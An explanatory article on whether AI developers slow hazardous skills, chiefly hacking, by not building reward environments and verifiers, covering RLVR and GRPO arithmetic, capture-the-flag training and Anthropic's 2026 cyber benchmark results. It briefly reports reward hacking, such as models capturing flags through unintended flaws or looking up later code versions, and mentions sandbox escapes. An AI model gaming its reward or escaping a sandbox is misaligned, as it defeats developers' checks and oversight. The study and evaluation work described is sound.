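# Declining to build training environments and automatic checkers for hazardous AI skills

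## What are reward environments and verifiers, and what would it mean not to build them?

A reward environment is a task setting in which an AI model practises and is rewarded for success. It includes a verifier, which automatically checks whether an attempt succeeded. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have relied on such environments since about 2024 to improve their models' skill in mathematics and programming. The same method works for some skills that can do serious damage, such as breaking into computers. One proposal for slowing the development of those skills is abstention, in which a developer chooses not to build reward environments for a hazardous skill, or not to train on them. Several quite different practices loosely fit that description, and telling them apart requires knowing what an environment consists of and how it changes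 a model.

### From text to practice

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more probable. The AI company Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists its pretraining text as public web pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models. Toner's *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* describes this stage as imitation learning, because it pushes the model towards patterns in what people have already written.

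Post-training follows. It makes the raw predictor into a usable assistant, and increasingly it adds skill as well. In one older form, people compare the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and its scores steer further training. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on post-training an open language model, introduced the name for an alternative: reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Here a fixed checking function replaces the reward model. The developer samples several answers to a prompt, runs the function on each, assigns a constant reward to the correct ones and zero to the rest, and updates the parameters so that answers like the rewarded ones become more probable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the objective in a form equivalent to maximising

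E[v(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is the task, y the model's attempt and v the verifier's score. The second term measures how far the model π has drifted from a reference copy π₀, and β sets how heavily that drift counts against it.

The model can learn a task without being shown how to do it, as long as there is a way to recognise success. Toner infers from this that while imitating human text tends to converge on human performance, training against an automatic check has no such natural stopping point.

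### Inside one environment

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the field for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They write that an environment usually has four parts: a prompt that sets an objective, the actions open to the model (running code, clicking buttons, searching documents), a surrounding context such as a file system or a copy of a website, and a grader, their word for the verifier. In a typical programming environment, the model receives a code repository with a bug, and the grader runs the repository's tests to see whether they now pass.

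Security training has an even simpler check. A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is an exercise that the player solves by retrieving a hidden string, the flag, from a system with a known kind of weakness. Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025), in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, built a training environment out of such exercises, all of them puzzles about breaking ciphers:

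- **Task.** A program picks one of 50 families of cipher, invents a random flag, encrypts it and wraps the result in a short story. It produced 5,000 training puzzles this way and could produce almost any number more.
- **Tools.** The model can write Python code and have a server run it, up to four times per attempt.
- **Sandbox.** The code runs in an isolated computing environment, so that mistakes stay inside it. Large developers need many of these at once; the system in the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) runs thousands in parallel.
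- **Verifier.** It compares the string the model submits with the flag the program hid.
- **Reward.** An exact match earns 1 point. Smaller amounts go to answers in the right format and to code that runs without error.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose parameters Meta has published, this way for 250 rounds on a single graphics processor. After training, the model solved 88% of unseen puzzles in at least one of eight tries, up from 35%.

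A string comparison can confirm that a model has the secret string, or flag, but not how the model got it. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe a test called ExploitGym, where a model must use one particular software flaw to reach the flag. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 of them through the intended flaw, and a second model had to judge each attempt to establish this. Practitioners call it reward hacking when a model collects reward without doing the intended task. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) claims that RLVR eliminates this risk because a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. That seems roughly right for formal proofs but too strong for most other tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees said robustness against reward hacking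 was their most important criterion of quality, and one described models that found the fix for a bug by looking up later versions of the same code.

Some tasks, such as legal analysis, can be judged well only by a person. In a small experiment, Muzsai and colleagues had their model make 32 attempts per round, so 250 rounds come to 8,000 attempts. A computer can compare 8,000 strings in well under a second, but a lawyer who spent half an hour on each of 8,000 memos would need 4,000 hours, or about two working years. Toner points out that with human graders, the model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay people to read, and harder tasks need scarcer readers. With automatic grading, the main limit is computing power.

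In *ClawGym II* (2026), which covers general office and computer tasks, a stronger model can grade the finished work against a written list of criteria. This lets developers train on many tasks that no simple program can score. Toner cautions that nothing guarantees such a judge will track what the developer cares about, and that developers have to check this separately for each kind of task.

### Why checking can be easier than doing

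A sudoku may take an hour to solve but a few seconds to check. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, calls this gap the asymmetry of verification and argues that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Some tasks have almost no gap. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, for example, is about as much work as adding them. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but it would take years to learn whether it helps people.

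Wei observes that work done beforehand can widen the gap between how hard a task is to solve and how hard it is to check, as when a teacher prepares an answer key or a programmer writes a thorough set of tests. Capture-the-flag exercises are an extreme case. Whoever sets the exercise hides the flag and knows the answer before the first attempt, so checking takes almost no effort, however long the break-in takes. A domain can therefore become trainable because somebody built the check, which is why a decision not to build one might matter.

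Wei lists five properties that make a task trainable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely follows real quality, and the score can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Capture-the-flag tasks do well on the first three, and their scores follow real quality fairly well, as the ExploitGym result shows. They don't rank solutions, but designers can fix that. For example, ExploitBench, another test that Cheng and colleagues describe, splits building an attack into 16 achievements and uses a program to score each one, with no human or model as judge.

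Wei supports his law with the history of AI benchmarks. Most of them were easy to check, and models have since solved most of them. He also says that benchmarks without easy checks struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few cases that could have counted against the law. I read it as a good rule of thumb about where progress comes fastest, which doesn't imply that hard-to-check skills fail to improve.

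How easily a task can be checked is also separate from whether it has a definite answer. In Toner's example, a proposed route for synthesising a chemical either works or doesn't, but finding out takes a laboratory. A program can quickly confirm that a poem obeys certain formal constraints, even though there is no single right poem.

The three hazardous skills at issue here differ a good deal in how easily a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, helps show this with a comparison across domains. Hacking takes place entirely on computers, and a program can often tell at once whether a break-in succeeded. For pathogen design, the final test of success requires biological materials and laboratory work, though software can score some of the intermediate steps. Manipulation succeeds only if real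 people change what they believe or do, which no program can determine from the text alone.

### Five choices that are easy to confuse

A developer can hold back at several points when dealing with a hazardous environment. Abstention differs from the other options in that the developer does not train a model on the environment.

| The developer's choice | What exists afterwards | Abstention? |
|---|---|---|
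| Never build the environment | No environment, and no model that practised in it | Yes |
| Build it only for testing | An environment, but no model that practised in it | Yes, as long as it stays a test |
| Build it, but leave it out of one model's training | An environment, and possibly other models that practised in it | Yes, for that model only |
| Train on it, but restrict access to the model | A model with the practised skill, behind a gate | No |
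| Build it, but do not publish it | A private environment, with or without training on it | Not by itself |

Never building has to include never buying, since specialised companies now sell ready-made environments to AI developers.

Testing is the usual reason to build a hazardous environment without training on it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network to measure how far models can get unaided. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. Such a test doesn't change the model's parameters, but the same environment can easily be used for training. Barber and Denain list three uses for an environment: reinforcement learning, benchmarking, and collecting successful attempts for a model to imitate. The last is also training, so a developer who does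 it has stopped abstaining even without reinforcement learning.

Claude Opus 5 is the clearest public example of leaving a skill out of one model's training. In the model's system card, Anthropic states that it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, and reports the model's results on five sets of such tasks. Anthropic said the same of the preceding model, Opus 4.8, in a statement quoted by the programmer Willison. Neither statement covers Anthropic's other models.

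Mythos Preview is an example of restricted access. In April 2026 Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release and let only a small number of organisations use it. Less than three months later the company released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards meant to block hacking, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The skill was in the model throughout, and Anthropic changed who could reach it and through which filters. Public accounts conflict on whether Mythos Preview had practised on hacking environments. The blogger Beren suspects that it had, and that Anthropic converted its existing safety tests into training environments, but he labels this speculation and claims no inside knowledge. Rathod (2026), also writing on a personal blog, quotes Anthropic's security team as saying that the skills emerged from general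 improvements without explicit training. Because of this conflict, the model is a poor example of deliberate cyber training.

Developers may keep an environment private for other reasons. CyScenarioBench, one of the tests Anthropic ran on Opus 5, is private so that its contents don't leak into training data and spoil the measurement. A developer could also keep an environment private while training on it. Publishing an environment lets everyone else train on it, whatever the publisher does with its own models. Muzsai and colleagues released their puzzles and training code, and Anthropic has released SCONE-bench, a test in which models attack simulated financial contracts.

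### What counts as a hazardous environment

A developer that decides to abstain must still choose which environments not to build. Many of the skills are dual-use, meaning useful for both protection and harm. Vulnerability discovery, which is finding software flaws that someone could misuse, is the first step in both attacking and repairing a program. Exploit development, which turns a known flaw into a working means of attack, is closer to causing harm, although defenders use it to learn which flaws are urgent. Anthropic had to make a similar distinction in the safeguards for Opus 5. They allow the model to look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but block the same search in compiled programs, which is more often an attacker's technique. Environments are harder to sort because even an ordinary programming exercise, such as fixing a faulty program, teaches a model some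 things that are useful to an intruder.

That last effect is an example of transfer, in which training in one domain improves skill in another. The model that Muzsai and colleagues trained on cipher puzzles also improved on picoCTF, a public collection of challenges that includes website attacks and digital forensics. Anthropic attributes whatever hacking skill Opus 5 has to general gains in capability. Toner notes that researchers have no principled way to predict how far training on one task will carry over to another. Declining to build environments and verifiers for a dangerous skill removes one way a model could acquire it, but how much of the skill would have come from that training has to be measured.

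## Why might a missing environment hold a dangerous skill back?

If general training carried over fully to hacking, leaving out hacking environments would achieve nothing. The case for abstention therefore depends on the empirical claim that models often lack a specific skill because they haven't practised it, rather than because they lack size or computing power. The blogger who suspects that Mythos Preview practised on hacking environments stated this claim most clearly in an April 2026 essay.

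According to the blogger, who works on post-training, enlarging a model and its pretraining brings broad but modest gains. When one skill jumps far ahead of the rest, it is usually because a developer built data and environments for it, as happened with competition mathematics and then with software engineering. Large models have much capacity that ordinary use doesn't bring out, and RLVR is very good at bringing it out for whichever task a developer picks. The blogger adds that small models can now fairly easily match performance that recently required a model with about a trillion parameters. The main obstacles are setting up the environments and collecting enough worked examples for the model to start succeeding.

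The blogger argues that hacking suits this kind of training almost perfectly, because success is easy to check, there is plenty of software to practise on, and developers had already built the sandboxes for their coding agents. Mythos Preview's test results seemed to fit this argument, with huge gains in hacking, substantial ones in programming and smaller ones in most other areas.

All this is openly speculative, though the jump in hacking skill is well documented. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure exploit development, and the evidence for a similar jump in vulnerability discovery is weaker. The benchmark results also don't show what caused the jump. Hacking relies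 heavily on programming, which improved too, and Anthropic's security team attributes the hacking skill to general improvements of that kind.

The blogger doesn't recommend leaving environments unbuilt, either. If environments are the bottleneck, a developer who doesn't build them keeps a skill below the level the model could reach. But building them takes little computing power, so the blogger expects other laboratories and the open-source community to do it, and thinks existing open models could probably match Mythos Preview within a year. On this view, the most dangerous information was that such training works at all, which anyone could infer from Anthropic's announcement.

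### What a model learns from a group of attempts

The need for first successes follows from the arithmetic of a common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The training program compares the rewards for several attempts at the same task, here 1 for success and 0 for failure, by computing an advantage for each attempt:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. A single lucky attempt has a strong effect when most attempts fail. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, the mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the success has an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26.

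If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (In practice, programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The rewards from that task then don't change the model's parameters, however much computing power the attempts used. The same happens if every attempt succeeds. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) derives the same result for models that use tools, as models in security environments usually do.

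If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^16.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds (p) | Chance of at least one success in 16 | Attempts needed for an even chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | about 6,900 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | about 690 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 69 |
| 0.05 | 56% | 14 |
| 0.2 | 97% | 4 |

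With 1,000 tasks at p = 0.001, a developer would run 16,000 attempts and could expect to learn something from about 16 of the tasks. At p = 0.05, the developer could expect to learn something from about 560 of them with the same number of attempts.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that models did worse on tests when they had failed every attempt at more of their training problems, with a correlation of −0.86. That fits the arithmetic, but a weaker model would fail more in both training and testing anyway.

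### Ways around a group of failures

Researchers have found several ways to shrink the "dead zone", the region where success is too rare to learn from. One, as the table suggests, is to make more attempts. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) notes that a fixed number of attempts per question is too few for hard questions and more than easy ones need. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) instead lets the model begin from part of a known solution, which generally raises its success rate and makes many of the hopeless problems learnable. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) can extract a training signal even from a group in which all eight attempts failed, by giving a teacher what the failures revealed. The need for at least one success is therefore specific to standard GRPO.

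A few worked solutions from a teacher can help a model learn to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave five small models up to 256 attempts at each of a set of mathematics problems. Across the five models, 538 problems remained unsolved. They then trained each model in three rounds. In each round, the model first imitated a teacher's solutions to a few problems near the limit of its ability (20 by design), then went through ordinary GRPO training. Afterwards the models could solve 226 of the 538. The total number unsolved fell only to 350, so the models must also have lost the ability to solve 38 problems that they could solve before.

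Ordinary RLVR, without the teacher, instead mostly made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the five models, more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. On a standard mathematics test, its score with one attempt per problem rose from 50% to 66%, but with 256 attempts it solved 95.4% of problems before training and 95.6% after. Whether RLVR can do more is disputed, and Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled training extended what a model could solve.

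For a hazardous skill, this suggests that leaving out the environment mainly keeps the model from becoming reliable. Without the training, a model that breaks into a certain kind of system once in 200 attempts would keep succeeding at about that rate rather than improving to half the time. It also suggests that a small set of expert solutions may deserve as much caution as the environment, since it can let the model learn from training tasks it would otherwise learn nothing from.

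### Why general skill makes a later environment more effective

The value of p for a hacking task can rise even while a developer declines to build hacking environments. Suppose an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, and a model gets each step right half the time. The whole attack works about once in 1,000 attempts, so about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. If better programming skill raises the success rate per step to 74%, the whole attack works in about 5% of attempts, and about 55% of groups contain a success. A hacking environment would then be useful for training about 35 times as often, even though the model has never trained in one.

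Real attacks are messier than this, but models clearly start from a higher level of skill than they used to. AISI wrote in its assessment of Mythos Preview that two years earlier the best available models could barely complete beginner-level security tasks. The blogger's explanation of the jump in hacking also depends on this effect, since it holds that software engineering skills produced the first successes and that training on attacks could build on them.

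Abstention should therefore matter most for tasks of middling difficulty, because a model would learn little from the environment when p is close to zero and has little left to learn when p is close to one. A developer who abstains for two years while improving a model's general skills may produce one that would learn hacking much faster than the original. If the developer then decides to build an environment, or if someone else obtains the parameters and has an environment ready, part of the delay disappears.

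### What targeted training added in three studies

Three studies from 2025 measured what happens when researchers add targeted effort to an existing model. One is the cipher training by Muzsai and colleagues. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent on a small budget. (This Wei is not the author of the verifier's law.) In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make an OpenAI model as dangerous as possible before the company published the model's parameters.

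| Study | Model and task | Before | After | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzsai and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, unseen cipher puzzles, eight tries each | 35% | 88% | RLVR |
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, 36 CTFs from a contest for high-school students | 58% with one try | Over 40% higher, or at least 81%, with repeated tries | Retrying with revised prompts, no training |
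| Wallace and colleagues, biology | gpt-oss-120b, questions on biological risk | Mostly refused on one test | Large gains on many tests | Reinforcement learning, mostly through fewer refusals and better web browsing |
| Wallace and colleagues, hacking | gpt-oss-120b, professional-level CTFs | Below OpenAI's o3 | Slightly higher, within the margin of error | RLVR, with no clear gain |

The scores in these studies are out of date. By June 2026, Epoch AI considered Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level CTFs that two of the studies used, essentially solved by Mythos Preview. The comparisons of the same model before and after still show which kinds of effort made a difference.

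#### Cipher puzzles

The gain in the cipher study came from RLVR, but its size is uncertain. The paper's introduction gives a starting score of 35%, while its results tables imply 10%. The 35% figure is probably the fairer baseline, because the 10% figure matches a test on puzzles of mixed difficulty, whereas the score after training covers only easy ones. The model's success rate per attempt during training also supports 35%. It began at about 10%, which would be hard to reconcile with solving only 10% of puzzles in eight tries.

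Some of the improvement had little to do with ciphers. At first the model often wrote a working program and then made up an answer instead of running it. The share of answers in the correct format doubled to nearly 80% within the first 50 rounds. The share of attempts that solved the puzzle rose more slowly, from 10% to 30% over the whole run.

The researchers also ran into the dead zone. They trained only on easy puzzles because early trials with harder ones had gone badly. In those trials, correct answers were so rare that the model learned to collect the smaller rewards for tidy formatting and valid code. This partial credit allowed it to learn from a group of failed attempts, but it led the model to stop working toward solutions.

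Transfer to other security exercises was uneven. The version trained without hints, which reached 88% on ciphers, gained only one percentage point on picoCTF. Versions that received hints during some or all of their training gained 11 points, according to the paper's table. Most picoCTF exercises come with files that the agent couldn't handle well, which may have hidden some transfer. Still, the large gain was mostly limited to the kind of task the model had practised.

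#### Retrying without training

Wei and colleagues limited their hypothetical attacker to eight hours on one H100, a graphics processor common in AI work, at a cost of less than $36. The attacker had no outside help and no access to a stronger model. Their best result needed no change to the model's parameters. After each failure, the model revised its own instructions for the task and tried again, which worked better than retrying with the same instructions. The comparison somewhat overstates the gain, because the baseline allows one try while the improved score counts a success on any of several.

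They also fine-tuned the model on its own 33 successful attempts at a separate set of practice exercises, a simple form of imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning. A moderate amount of this training improved results on unseen exercises, whether the model had one try or many. Longer training made the attempts more alike, so extra tries helped less.

Even without training, the retrying depended on a check that showed when an attempt had worked. Real targets often provide such a check, because an intruder can usually tell whether a break-in succeeded, and a developer can't remove it by declining to build an environment. But Wei and colleagues note that a live system may limit retries by locking accounts or responding in other ways after a few failures, while a copy on the attacker's own computer allows endless fresh starts. Against a live system, reliability on the first try matters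 most, and RLVR tends to improve it.

#### The worst case for gpt-oss

OpenAI planned to release gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its parameters and train it further. Wallace and colleagues therefore used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software to simulate an adversary with good technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing.

In biology, many scores rose substantially. The researchers attribute most of the improvement to the model no longer refusing questions and to its use of a web browser. On one set of questions, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the trained version exceeded the approximate expert level of 20%. The training that ended refusals rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, so that part of the gain did not come from learning new biology through a verifier. The model stayed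 below the expert level of 54% at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built extra training data to address that weakness. All of these were written tests, which measure knowledge and reasoning but not the ability to carry out laboratory work.

For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with a command line and a web browser as tools. The trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level exercises, according to OpenAI's model card, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, where a model has to chain several steps, every model scored 0% without hints. Three other methods, including imitating a stronger model's successful attempts, added no more than 4 percentage points.

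Wallace and colleagues report that the model had never refused the security tasks, so ending refusals didn't help, and that browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on general agent tasks, so the researchers weren't surprised that security training added little.

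Half-hearted effort is an unlikely explanation, though hard to rule out. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and found that OpenAI had acted on all four of its urgent recommendations for drawing out more skill. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published the threshold at which it would call a model's capability "High". Without that threshold, it is harder to judge whether the trained model was safe to release, but the comparison of the model before and after training is unaffected.

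The contrast with the cipher study has at least two plausible explanations. One is that gpt-oss gained less because general training had already taught it most of what the exercises could teach, whereas Llama-3.1-8B was a small model that often failed to run its own code, so almost any practice with tools could help it. If so, declining to build environments will hold the skill back less as general training improves. The other is that the OpenAI team had only 264 exercises, compared with 5,000 cipher puzzles, and the team acknowledges that its data was small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. A larger and more realistic set of environments might have produced the kind of jump the blogger describes.

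## What happened when Anthropic left cyber tasks out of training?

Anthropic's 2026 releases are the largest public test of abstention. The company left cybersecurity tasks out of the training of at least two leading models, then published their hacking scores beside those of Claude Mythos 5, its strongest model at the time. These models still improved at hacking very quickly. By July, one of them roughly matched Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but lagged at turning them into working attacks. It is hard to establish how much of that lag came from the missing training.

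### The releases from April to July 2026

Opus 4.7, part of Anthropic's general-purpose Opus line, came out on 16 April, nine days after the company announced Mythos Preview. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic had tried during training to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber skills relative to Mythos Preview. The phrase suggests holding back one skill while others improve, but it doesn't identify a method. A developer could abstain, which means leaving out hacking tasks, or use another method, such as removing security texts from the training data or training the model away from a skill it already had.

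Anthropic was more definite about Opus 4.8, released at the end of May, and said it had intentionally avoided training the model on cyber tasks. In the model's system card, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has strict safeguards and is available to everyone. Mythos 5 has fewer, and at launch only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use it. Anthropic said Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world, so it is a natural comparison for the models trained without cyber tasks.

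Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July. Quartz (2026) reported that the company had again withheld cyber-focused training and that the model had still improved at hacking. In the system card, Anthropic writes that any such skill "likely" comes from general improvements. The company infers this from having left out the cyber training, and the card reports no experiment that separates the effects of general improvements from those of cyber-focused training.

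### How Anthropic measured the difference

Anthropic ran the following tests itself with its safeguards turned off, so the scores reflect what a model can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from it.

- **Firefox 147.** The model receives 50 groups of crashes that an earlier Claude model found in an old version of the browser. It has to pick a promising crash and build a working attack on the browser's JavaScript engine, without some of the protections that surround the engine in a real browser. Five attempts per group make 250 in total.
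- **ExploitBench.** The model attacks 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. The last of the test's 16 achievements is full control over what the engine runs. Each model makes 410 runs. In half of them, an automatic message urges the model to continue if it stops early.
- **OSS-Fuzz.** The model searches for flaws at about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, with no hints about where the flaws are. It scores something for causing a relevant crash and gets the top score for taking control of the program's execution.
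- **CyScenarioBench.** The security company Irregular designed these multi-stage attacks on simulated networks, which include monitoring systems and simulated employees. Anthropic used nine of the challenges.

A simple way to compare the three models is to ask how far Opus 5 moved from Opus 4.8's score towards Mythos 5's:

share of gap closed = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) / (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

For full exploits in Firefox, this gives (52.4 − 8.8) / (88.4 − 8.8), or about 55%.

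| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147, attempts with any progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench, average achievements out of 16, with reminders to continue | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
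| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any score | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with the top score | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

The most informative comparison is between the two Opus models, which came out eight weeks apart. Anthropic says it kept cyber tasks out of the training of both. Yet complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 for the earlier model to 99 for the later one, and working Firefox exploits rose from 22 to 131. If Anthropic excluded the same kinds of tasks both times, something other than deliberate hacking practice produced the increase. This is strong evidence that skills transfer from other training, including to exploit development, where abstention looks most promising.

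### Finding flaws and using them

Within each of the first three tests, Opus 5 closed less of the gap on finished attacks than on the earlier stages. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic described the difference as a deliberate result of not training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. That explanation is plausible because looking for flaws resembles the code review and debugging that any programming model practises, while developing exploits requires techniques that ordinary programmers rarely need.

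But a similar pattern could appear without any special gap in training. Small differences in reliability compound over an attack with many steps. If one model completes each of ten steps 97% of the time and another 93% of the time, the first completes the whole sequence 74% of the time and the second only 48%. A model that is slightly better at everything could therefore complete many more exploits.

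The near-perfect match in flaw finding also needs some caution, because the test has probably hit a ceiling. Mythos 5.1, released in September, scored on 78.7% of the OSS-Fuzz targets, slightly fewer than either Mythos 5 or Opus 5, yet Anthropic reports that it earned 17 top scores, up from 13 for Mythos 5. All three models scored on about 79% of the targets despite having very different exploit skills. The 99% in the table therefore means that Opus 5 reached this ceiling, and Mythos 5 may still be better at finding flaws that the test doesn't contain. Anthropic treats the partial scores on Firefox as further evidence about finding flaws, but the model receives the crashes in advance there, so those scores are better read as progress in the early stages of an attack.

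The choice of scale also matters, because going from almost no successes to a few may require more new skill than adding the same number later. One way to allow for this is to compare the logarithms of the odds (successes divided by failures). On that scale, Opus 5 closed 91% of the ExploitBench gap in complete exploits, compared with 75% without this adjustment. The Firefox figure hardly changes, at 56%.

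The CyScenarioBench figure is the least reliable. The benchmark has only nine challenges, each worth about 11 percentage points, so the 13-point gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is little more than one challenge. Anthropic's September results put Opus 5 at 53.0% instead of 33.7%, according to 三村 (2026), in *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開*, a Japanese security news report. The two scores can't belong to the same measurement series, and the 19-point difference between them is larger than the July gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

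Anthropic says that Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 on ExploitGym with the two-hour limit per flaw rather than the six-hour one. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, nonetheless judged that Opus 5 can't string together many exploits as Mythos 5 can, and attributed part of the difference to the cyber training Anthropic avoided. ExploitGym is less reliable for comparing models because each model judges whether its own exploits used the intended flaw, so a more lenient judge would raise its own score.

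### A different result on simulated networks

The UK's AISI tested an earlier snapshot of Opus 5 on three simulated networks, allowing up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It concluded that the snapshot performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic reprinted the findings in the system card.

Opus 5 completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step corporate attack, in 8 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview initially completed it in 3 of 10. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With so few attempts, the difference between 6 and 8 could easily be chance, but nothing in these results suggests that leaving cyber tasks out of training made Opus 5 weaker.

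"Doing Life" is a similar network with some basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine. No model has completed it. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step beyond the best attempts by the two Mythos models, but it completed fewer steps on average than either. The third simulation, "Cooling Tower", represents an industrial control system. Only Mythos Preview has completed it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 5 completed more steps on average than Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was supposed to be an upgrade to Mythos Preview but did worse here, so small differences between models may not mean much.

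The design of AISI's networks probably explains why Opus 5 matches Mythos 5 here but trails it on Firefox. AISI built the networks around common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An intruder can get a long way by combining these and may never need to build a difficult new exploit. Planning, persistence and competent use of software tools matter more, and general training improves all three.

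AISI judged Opus 5 capable of attacking small, weakly secured corporate networks once it has gained a foothold. AISI's simulations have no human defenders, and their monitoring records intrusions but doesn't respond to them, so the results are weaker evidence about well-defended organisations. For small, poorly secured networks, though, AISI could detect no protection from leaving cyber tasks out of training when it compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5.

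### Opus 5.5 and the models after it

The remaining gap between the two lines soon closed. Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, was a large step up in exploit development. Anthropic reports that it produced full Firefox exploits in 98.0% of attempts and complete exploits in 222 of the 410 ExploitBench runs. Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) places it at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. Anthropic's system card says Opus 5.5 met or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test reported there. 三村 lists September CyScenarioBench results of 67.6% for Opus 5.5, 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 53.0% for Opus 5.

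Opus 5 was still behind Mythos 5 at exploit development six weeks after Mythos 5 came out, but Opus 5.5 had passed Mythos 5 by week fifteen. Measured between release dates, the Opus line therefore took between six and fifteen weeks to catch up. Leaving cyber tasks out of training probably didn't cause all of that lag.

It is unclear whether Anthropic also left cyber tasks out of training for Opus 5.5. The cyber paragraph in the executive summary of Opus 5's system card describes that model as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks", but the corresponding paragraph for Opus 5.5 has no such statement. Anthropic may have changed its practice, or it may only have stopped mentioning it there. The introduction to the cyber chapter in the Mythos 5.1 card also has no statement either way.

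Anthropic released the next pair of models on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic, 2026). They are again one model with two sets of safeguards. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported better vulnerability discovery. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the system card's general summary of training. This doesn't settle whether Anthropic used cyber tasks, because the general summary in the Opus 5 card doesn't mention them, even though Anthropic says in other parts of that card that it left them out.

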